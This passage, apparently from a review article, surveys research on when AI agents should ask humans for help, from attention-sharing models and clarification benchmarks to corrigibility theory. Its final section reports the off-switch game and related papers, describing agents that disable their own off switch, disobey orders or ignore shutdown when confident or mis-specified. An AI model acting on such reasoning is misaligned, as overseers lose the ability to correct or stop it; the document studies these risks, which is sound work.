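A search that isn't worthwhile for a lone agent can become worthwhile when agents account for the delays they cause each other. Suppose a search reduces utility by 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time. The manager is available a quarter of the time, each period of delay reduces utility by 1, and each answer from the manager reduces it by 0.5. If a lone agent has already asked the manager, a successful search saves an expected four periods of delay and the manager's answer, for a total of 4.5. The search's expected benefit is 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, which is less than 1.5, so the agent shouldn't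 search. If a second agent has a question that only the manager can answer, success also saves the pair an expected four periods of waiting for each other. The expected benefit rises to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, so the first agent should search.

### How much the policy saved

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the optimum in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, varying the amount of other work, the manager's availability, and the cost and success rate of searches. They also tested three standard rules and a version of their planner without the prices.

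| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Largest cost above optimum | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Same planner without prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, random order | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |
| Work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |

The planner without prices is already close to the optimum, so most of the 18% to 31% saving comes from choosing well whether each agent should search, work or ask. The prices matter more in larger groups. In simulations, they reduced costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

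The pairwise estimate can miss a conflict that involves three or more agents. Suppose five agents each have two periods of other work left and the manager is always available. The manager could answer any two before their work runs out, so every pairwise estimate is zero, but could not answer all five in time. The policy therefore has the manager answer when answering and waiting seem equally good. When Wang and colleagues reversed this tie-breaking rule, the largest gap rose from 1.87% to 15.2%.

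In a case study, agents running on the language model gpt-6.1-sol had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a limit the manager hadn't stated. Without knowing the limit, they could still pick out the current quotes from a list and work out each supplier's total cost. A search returned six documents, including drafts and outdated versions, which contained the real limit only if the search succeeded. A script played the manager. Each policy handled the same ten sets of four purchases in each setting, with these average costs.

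| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The prices made a clear difference only when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. The saving then averaged 11.2%, but it varied so much between the ten sets that the model's prediction of 9.4% is a better guide.

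The agents made no mistakes. They recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 document sets that lacked the real limit. The case study shows that language-model agents can carry out the policy, but it provides little evidence about whether real offices resemble the model, because the manager's availability and the search results came from the model's own probabilities.

### One operator and many robots

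Robotics researchers had already studied how to divide an operator's time. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) consider delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and can't continue without help. Each robot has eight stretches of road to cover and may be moving or stuck on each, so it has 17 possible states, including arrival. Ten robots together have about two trillion possible states.

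One approach models the sharing of human operators among robots as a restless bandit, a problem of dividing a limited resource among options that keep changing even when they don't receive it. The model adds a hypothetical charge for each step of human help. A robot's Whittle index is the highest charge at which help is still worthwhile in its current state, and the operators help the robots with the highest indices. The computer can calculate each robot's index separately, so adding a robot doesn't change the other indices.

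In tests with up to four robots and two operators, this policy's cost was at most 1.13 times the optimum. With more robots, it beat a rule that sent operators only to stuck robots, since it could also send help before a robot got stuck. The index ranks robots by evaluating each one separately. Wang and colleagues prove that such a ranking can't always be optimal in their setting, but an excess cost of at most 13% is consistent with their finding that reversals are rare.

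Some robots don't need help but would finish sooner with it. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) shows how to plan which tasks an operator should take over, and in what order, so that the whole team finishes as early as possible. A robot may have to wait for the operator, so help that speeds up one task can still delay the robot overall.

An operator's time is worth even more if the robots learn from it. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 robots that shared ten supervisors and one learned control program, so teaching one robot improved them all. Their method normally helps stuck robots first, then those most uncertain, then those most at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can teach instead. The method achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit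 of human time as the methods they compared it with.

The simulated supervisors were trained programs. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the method did only slightly better than the others. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves. A robot that learns from them becomes uncertain which move to make, even though it doesn't need help.

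### When the operator's skill is unknown

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer and every successful search is correct. But if a manager misremembers a rule, every agent that asks about it may make the same mistake. Dahiya and colleagues account for operator failures, but assume that the planner is given the failure rate.

Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, drop that assumption. Each robot plans as if it had the operator to itself, then bids how much more reward it expects with help now than without it. The operator helps the highest bidder, and all the robots use the outcome of that help to update a shared belief about the operator's skill.

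A robot that considered only its own tasks would undervalue information about the operator's ability. Suppose one robot has many unimportant tasks and another will soon have an important one. Letting the operator try an unimportant task shows whether to trust them with the important one, but the benefit goes to the other robot. Costen and colleagues therefore add to the bid a bonus for reducing uncertainty about the operator.

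In a simulation with four robots and an operator of unknown skill, bidding earned an average reward of −132, compared with −200 for the index method. The index method had to rely on assumed success rates that it couldn't correct, so the gap shows how much reward that assumption can lose, not how the methods compare under the conditions the index method was designed for. Bidding took two minutes of computation per decision. The operator's skill stayed constant, so neither method accounted for an operator who tires as requests increase.

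### Wrong estimates and separate controllers

The pairwise policy needs estimates of how often facts are on record, how often searches find them, and how often the human is available. Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values in 144 four-task cases. With correct values, its cost averaged 0.10% above the optimum. The worst error was underestimating availability by 0.2, which raised the average gap to 0.74% and the largest to 10.3%. With the same error, the planner without prices had a smaller average gap of 0.53% and a largest gap of 5.8%, probably because the pairwise policy puts a higher price on a human who seems harder to reach, so its agents avoid asking even when the human is free.

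The policy also needs a central controller that can see every task and decide what each agent does. This is reasonable for one company's agents on one platform, and the computation is fast enough, since a decision for 48 tasks took 44 milliseconds. Central control is harder to arrange if a person uses a calendar agent from one company and a coding agent from another. Neither agent can see how urgent the other's question is, and each company has a reason to put its own agent's questions first.

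Bidding for the human's attention needs less central planning but still relies on honest and comparable bids. Even with honest bids, the optimizer's curse applies, because the highest bid may come from the agent that most overestimates its need for help. Agents that are overconfident, as many language models are on long tasks, will bid too little and may fail without help.

### The time it takes to change subject

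A person who switches between agents has to remember or work out what each one was doing. Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors can switch instantly and always understand each robot's situation, although their method keeps a supervisor with a robot for a minimum time. Wang and colleagues assign the same cost to answering a question whether or not the previous one came from the same agent.

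Suppose four agents each have five questions for the same manager. An answer takes two minutes, and changing subject takes another three. If the manager deals with one agent at a time, all 20 answers take 52 minutes. If the manager switches agents after every answer, they take 100 minutes, but every agent gets its first answer within 20 minutes, instead of the last agent waiting 44. The best order therefore depends on both the subject the manager has just dealt with and the urgency of each question.

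Experiments with robots suggest that interruptions do less harm than people feel. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, found that a robot's questions only slightly reduced people's performance on another task, but made the robot seem significantly less helpful. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, had 39 people monitor remote robots while dealing with robot faults or messages. The interruptions did not significantly change their performance, but the number of robots made a large difference.

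Resuming a long programming task is probably harder than returning to a robot on a screen. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 people who regularly ran several coding agents at once, all of them developers, and found that the developers had to recover each session's context after an interruption. The researchers built an interface to make the sessions easier to coordinate and monitor, but note that this doesn't by itself make the agents' work easier to check.

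People also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, but the manager in Wang and colleagues' model answers one per period and is no more likely to be available just after answering than at any other time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with sittings would favour having questions ready when a sitting begins. An agent might then do well to submit a question it could still answer by searching, because the next sitting may be hours away.

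## Do language-model agents ask at the right time?

Each purchasing agent in the last section lacked one fact, and its planner knew how likely that fact was to be on record. Requests to language-model agents are rarely so well defined. Someone who says "book me a flight to London" may leave out the budget, the departure time, the number of stops they will accept, and other details no designer thought to list. The possible actions and replies are just as open-ended. The model therefore has to work out what the user might mean, how likely each meaning is, which questions could settle it and, often, how good each outcome would be, all of which designers specified in earlier systems.

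### Calculating what a question is worth

Dong and colleagues apply the value-of-information formula from the invoice example, with the model filling in the numbers.

1. Take a list of things the user might want, and have the model give each a probability.
2. Have the model write a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, have the model predict how a user with each intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities gives the chance of each answer.
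4. Add each imagined answer to the conversation and have the model estimate the probabilities again.
5. From these numbers, work out each question's value of information and subtract the cost of asking it.
6. If the best question has a positive result, ask it and start again with the real reply. Otherwise, act.

Suppose the user might want the cheapest flight (50%), the fastest (30%) or a refundable one (20%). The right kind of ticket is worth 10 and the wrong kind 2, so booking the cheapest is worth 6 on average. If the agent first asks whether price matters most, half the time the user will say yes, and the cheapest flight is then worth 10. Otherwise the fastest flight is the best guess, worth 6.8 on average. The overall average is 8.4, so asking about price adds 2.4. Asking whether the ticket must be refundable adds only 1.6. The agent should ask about price if asking a question lowers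 the value by 1, but book the cheapest flight without asking if it lowers the value by 3.

Step 4 is the weak point, because the model estimates the new probabilities instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. If it becomes 70% sure of the cheapest flight whichever answer it imagines, a useless question will seem worth 1.6. The agent also picks the best-looking of several questions, so the optimizer's curse adds to the overestimate, which here favours asking.

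Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The agent had to guess which of 100 animals someone was thinking of, diagnose one of 15 diseases, choose a flight for a user whose five earlier choices it had seen, or buy a product from a request with details removed. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to stop asking when it was ready, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

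The next table gives GPT-4.1's results on a mixed task of ten animal games, worth 1 each, and one diagnosis, worth 10.

| Method | Questions asked | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if a question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model stops when ready | 184 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 91 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Always ask 10 per case | 110 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
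| Always ask 20 per animal, 10 per diagnosis | 210 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Calculate the value | About 125 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Dong and colleagues emphasize that calculating whether to ask scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But 90% was the highest threshold they report for GPT-4.1, and scores were still rising with the threshold, so a stricter one might have closed some of the gap. Asking as many questions as possible did slightly better than calculating when the penalty per question was near zero, but calculating did better once the penalty exceeded about 0.013.

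The calculating agent's advantage over the threshold agent comes from the difference in stakes between tasks. In one diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped at 90% confidence and was wrong, while the calculating agent asked four more questions and was right. In one animal game, the calculating agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident, because another question wasn't worth asking. The threshold agent asked 17 questions, and both agents guessed the animal correctly.

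With Gemini, simpler rules scored higher than the calculation at the two highest question costs. When a question cost 0.20, never asking scored 0 and the calculation scored −0.96, so the agent must have asked questions that weren't worth their cost. This would happen if the model overestimated how much it would learn by asking.

### When a correction costs less than a question

The flight agent could also show the user a draft booking. Suppose answering a question and correcting a draft each take the user one unit of effort, and a correction tells the agent exactly what the user wants. Half the drafts will need correcting, so showing a draft takes 0.5 units on average. A question takes at least one unit, and more if it needs a follow-up, so the agent should show the draft. If it buys a non-refundable ticket instead, the correction will come too late.

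REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), includes possible corrections in the value of acting. It also replaces the fixed list of intents with hypotheses that the model writes about what the user wants. The model proposes several actions and scores each one against each hypothesis.

On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions on that task. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked, so some of the gain must come from how it chooses actions or uses the answers, rather than from when it asks.

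In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found that asking first added nothing. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way. They asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort, whether or not a question would have helped.

### What simulated users leave out

Both studies used software to simulate the user, and the researchers set the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues also valued a diagnosis ten times as highly as an animal, and assumed that the tenth question annoyed the user no more than the first. A real user may find the tenth much more annoying, and may not be able to say how much a correct booking is worth.

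Tang, Fan and colleagues tested how closely simulated replies resemble real ones. The same planning agent worked on 22 tasks with 19 people and with a language model playing the operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for the simulated operator. An agent tuned on simulated users may therefore rely on one reply to correct a plan when it will need two or three from a real person.

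The agent doesn't always do better with a simulated operator than with people. Its first plan was impossible to carry out in 48.5% of sessions with the simulated operator and 33% with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%.

A clear answer can also be useless. In one *PersonaCUABench* (2026) test, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed every time. A calculation that assumes the reply will help would have overvalued that question.

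### How quickly an answer loses its value

A draft is cheap to correct only while little work depends on it. An agent that has built a quarterly report around calendar quarters has to start again if the user meant fiscal ones. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work already committed).

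The researchers measured the decline with 84 tasks that each lacked some information. At a chosen point in each run, they inserted a "user" message supplying the missing information, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions in these runs, so their skill at asking didn't affect the results. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, by how far through the task the message arrived.

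| Missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, programming | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, programming | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, programming | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

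The goal is what the agent should produce, the input is the data it should use, and a constraint is a rule the result must satisfy. In the tool-use tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, information about the goal lost about three quarters of its benefit between the 10% and 30% points. By then the agent had usually committed to an approach. Information about the input lost value more slowly, partly because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look for it.

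Gulati and colleagues' detailed results don't support the conclusion in their summary that asking after the halfway point is worse than never asking. In the programming tasks, information helped even at the 90% point. The clearest harm came from late information about the input in the tool-use tasks, where success fell from 33% to 25%, but that drop is based on 28 cases. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated office, agents rarely succeeded even with full information, so timing made little difference.

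An agent can't always ask its questions at the start, because it may have to begin work to find out what is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks that were each missing several pieces of information. The model asked about 61% of the missing pieces when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent should therefore settle the goal before it starts, then inspect its environment before asking about details.

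Agents that could choose when to ask did so late, if at all. In 100 office sessions for each model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing, and the models might have asked even less without it. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task lacked some information, although some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, so asking more often did not by itself lead to better work.

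### Do agents notice what they are missing?

HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask for help when they need it, using 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, three to five essential details were removed, made vague or contradicted, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which supplies a detail only if asked about it. Guessing almost never works, so the agent has to find every gap.

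The test scores questions by combining precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%.

On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, four leading models in April 2026 solved 67% to 91% of the tasks when they had all the details. When they had to ask for missing details, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. Newer models do far better. These scores are from the benchmark's leaderboard in early December 2026 and have margins of error of 4 to 6 points.

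| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |

The score appears to be the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in April, so some of the progress may come from changes to the test. Even so, the best models now score close to what the April models did with full information.

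These conditions favour asking. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. The colleague replies at once and is always right, and a useless question doesn't lower the score in the table.

Agents ask much less when a request looks complete. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users wanted information but left out some of their requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone, and the best one asked for just 44% of the information that only the user could supply.

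*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) hid the entire task description. GPT-5.6 Sol could ask what the task was, but it carried on acting in 81% of its responses in a household simulation, 37% in a science simulation and 95% in an online shop.

Many of the questions agents ask are about things they have already been told or that wouldn't change their plan. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Tang, Fan and colleagues paired each fact that changed the best plan with a similar one that didn't. For example, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affected the best plan, but the other's 10:40 deadline didn't. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. An agent that worked out how each answer would affect its plan should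 show a much larger difference.

Success rates can hide these failures. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 78 successes on tasks with an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent had picked the right item while at least two were still plausible. Agents that guess correctly in tests may guess badly when the user's wishes are less typical.

### Questions and interruptions in real use

Coding agents provide most of the evidence from real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which hands part of the decision to the person. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

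New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns over a similar range of experience. A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it (4.5%). Users corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent stopped so much less often than Anthropic had reported. The two studies covered different users and months, and they may also have defined a clarifying question differently, because language models did much of the classifying in both.

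The 46% does not by itself mean that the agent should ask far more often. Suppose a question takes 1 unit of the user's effort, a correction takes 3, and a question before every turn would prevent a quarter of the corrections. The questions would then save about 0.35 units per turn (0.46 × 0.25 × 3) but use 1. Asking is worthwhile only on turns where it has more than a one in three chance of preventing a correction. Some objections are also a normal part of how people work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went along.

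The software around a model also affects how often an agent interrupts people. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a second model review risky actions and explain any refusal to the agent, which can then try something safer. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but that is a share of actions rather than chats, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much interruptions fell.

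These rates do not show whether the agent asked at the right time. If 3% of turns need a question, an agent that asks in 3% of turns may have asked in exactly those turns or in none of them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To measure timing, researchers would need to sample turns in which the agent did not ask and have the users say whether they would have wanted a question.

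### When calculation beats the alternatives

Calculation has the clearest advantage over a confidence threshold when the stakes vary from case to case. In the shopping task, where every purchase mattered equally, GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 with either method when the penalty for asking was low. A company whose agent makes one kind of decision, with stakes that stay the same, can tune a threshold once and get nearly the same results.

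Plain instructions are enough when the rule can be written down. In *DelegationBench* (2026), ten models followed explicit rules about what they could do alone with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, but they did worse when the limits of their authority were ambiguous. General encouragement to ask is less dependable. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave coding products detailed guidance on asking and an extra tool for doing so. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask, and Claude Code to a ban on inferring the answer from existing code.

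Pressing an agent to ask also doesn't ensure that its questions are useful. When researchers made agents ask one question per session in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), 6% to 10% of the questions from most models uncovered a rule that would matter later, compared with 10% to 22% for models that asked readily on their own. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found that encouraging Claude Opus 4.7 to ask helped it get through more of the intermediate steps of a search but slightly lowered the accuracy of its final answers.

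Training is the strongest alternative to calculation. REVOIR beat one trained model, but Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues improved both the questions and the success rate of a mid-sized model by rewarding it for a high Ask-F1, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other. The comparisons that favour calculation involve guessing, diagnosis, shopping and household planning, where outcomes are easy to score. They don't include long programming tasks, where the newest models have improved most. Calculation still has the advantage that a user who is busy today can raise the penalty for asking a question without anyone retraining the model.

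*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate program to predict, for each possible action, the chance of success, the burden on the user and the risk of a critical error. A fixed formula combines these predictions into a utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest utility. Training the program requires many attempts per action. For example, if asking leads to success 60% of the time and acting 50%, comparing a single attempt at each will make acting look better 20% of the time and produce a tie 50% of the time.

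Calculating the value of a question before asking it is a poor choice when questions take almost no effort to ask and answer, when the user can easily correct a draft, or when the model badly overestimates what it will learn. The calculation also takes time. An agent with five yes-or-no questions must consider ten possible answers and revise its beliefs for each before it says anything. It also can't value a question about a possibility it hasn't thought of, as with the agent that never considered that an invoice might already be paid.

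## Should the agent's own calculation settle the matter?

When an agent calculates whether to ask a human, a mistake in its inputs can stop it from asking and so keep anyone from noticing the mistake. Suppose someone setting up the invoice agent enters the loss from a fraudulent payment as 5 instead of 50. When the agent is 90% sure that an invoice is genuine, it calculates that a perfect answer from the manager is worth 0.5. Asking costs 1, so the agent pays the invoice without asking, and the manager never gets a chance to point out the typing error.

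The main objection to letting an agent calculate when to hand over control is that the result depends on the agent's own goals, cost figures and model of the human. If one of these is wrong, the same error that makes the agent act badly can also lead it to conclude that nobody needs to check.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision in which a robot has three options. The robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

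- Act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its own off switch. The result is U.
- Switch itself off. The result is 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human either allows it, for a result of U, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

The robot's only aim is to maximize the human's utility. If it waits for the human to decide, a rational human allows the action when its utility to them, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less, because the human can choose differently for each value of U, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them.

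In the invoice case, with the correct figures, U is either 10 or −50. If the robot is 90% sure that the invoice is genuine, its incentive to leave the switch alone is 5, the same as the value of a perfect answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their theorem restates the value-of-information result. The robot has no reason to resist being switched off, since a rational human would switch it off only if the action were harmful.

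The incentive shrinks if the human makes mistakes or the robot becomes more certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

This human errs often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is, and a larger β means more errors. The next table applies their formula to the invoice figures, with β at 0, 2, 5 and 50, to show how much better waiting is than acting alone.

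| Good actions the human stops | Bad actions the human allows | Robot 90% sure | Robot 99% sure | Robot 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.7% | Almost none | 4.9 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| 12% | Almost none | 3.9 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| 45% | 27% | −0.4 | −4.1 | −4.5 |

A robot that is 99.9% sure its action is good should bypass even a human who wrongly stops fewer than one in a hundred good actions. If the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs.

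When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot).

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its utility rises. If the human presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and only the loss remains, so the robot should protect itself from the human as it would from any other random hazard.

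Sometimes the agent's own calculation should settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a car to ignore a competent adult if it wrongly believed that the adult was as unreliable as a toddler. Designers could strengthen the agent's incentive to let people switch it off by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but it would then do its job less well, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

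The game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that slightly changing the assumption that the game happens once, that the human is rational, or that feedback carries no penalty can produce an agent that resists correction. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the game, in which an agent learns what a person wants by observing their behavior. Corrigibility is an agent's openness to correction and shutdown. Handoff models nearly always include a penalty for feedback. If each question carries a penalty of 1, a robot that is 99% sure should not ask even a perfect human.

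But the game treats not asking and disabling the switch as the same action, even though not asking is a much smaller step. An agent that skips a question to save its user's time can still leave the stop button working, which has almost no downside. The burden of interrupting the user is a reason to ask less often, but not to prevent the user from stepping in. A belief that the user makes mistakes can be a reason for both, so an error in that belief is more dangerous than an error about the burden of interrupting.

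### When obedience costs value

The best argument for letting the agent judge is that people give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants and then acts on its best estimate. With a correct model, the second robot always does at least as well. Obeying every order is the best policy only if the human never errs, and the second robot can outperform the first only by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the second robot eventually gained most from disobeying the people who gave the worst orders, although it took longer to learn what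 they wanted.

The proof assumes that the robot knows everything the person might care about. Suppose a travel-booking agent records only each hotel's price and distance from the station. Hotel A is cheap and near, B is average on both, and C is expensive and far. If the agent scores hotels by a weighted sum of price and distance, no weights make B the single best choice. When the user orders B because it has a lift, the agent will treat the order as a mistake and book a different hotel.

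In the simulations, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include features that may be irrelevant rather than risk omitting relevant ones.

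Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question and checks, for each one, whether its estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the answer isn't nearly always yes, the model is probably missing features, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

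### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a robot can pass this test and still be dangerous. Suppose the human keeps choosing the better of two actions, but the robot's model records both as the same action. The robot predicts every order perfectly, so it stops obeying, acts on its own estimate, and performs the worse action every time. If the better action is to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

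Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot value the risky option at 2 or 54. A robot with the error takes the risky option whatever the human orders, because both values are above 1. The error therefore leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, more than the human can gain in all the others.

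Adding a shutdown order halfway through doesn't help. The faulty robot calculates a value of 0 for shutting down and at least 2 for continuing, so it continues. It is uncertain about the human's preferences, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, and assigns them the right odds, but it has no doubt about the part of its model that is wrong.

If the programmers make the robot shut down on command, without any calculation, the human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it goes for the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. The robot might still find a route that avoids the point where the human can stop it. Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down at once, which is worth nothing to the human. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if the detour leaves it slightly worse off, but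 fails if the detour leaves it slightly better off.

Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that people can verify line by line and that overrides the rest of the system. The agent should have a slight reason to keep it. Carey built the games to fail, so they can't show how common such errors are. But a shutdown button is for cases where the other safeguards have already failed, so it shouldn't need a correct reward function to work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that an agent with well-founded doubts about its goal has reason to preserve human control, but only if it also has a correct model of the human.

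Designers could also try to choose rewards that make autonomy safe. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. If the rewards have a certain structure and asking is a burden for the agent, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. In a simulated grid test, the agent learned to ask near lava and the human learned to oversee it there, which eliminated unsafe moves even though the human could only pick a random safe move. However, the human can't override an agent that doesn't ask, and the guarantee holds only if the designer gets the rewards right, which are the same figures that may be wrong according to the objection.

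### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant, but real agents often know things that their users don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may then do better by not waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational and asking uses no time or other resources.

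In one example, an agent has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code suits. The four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

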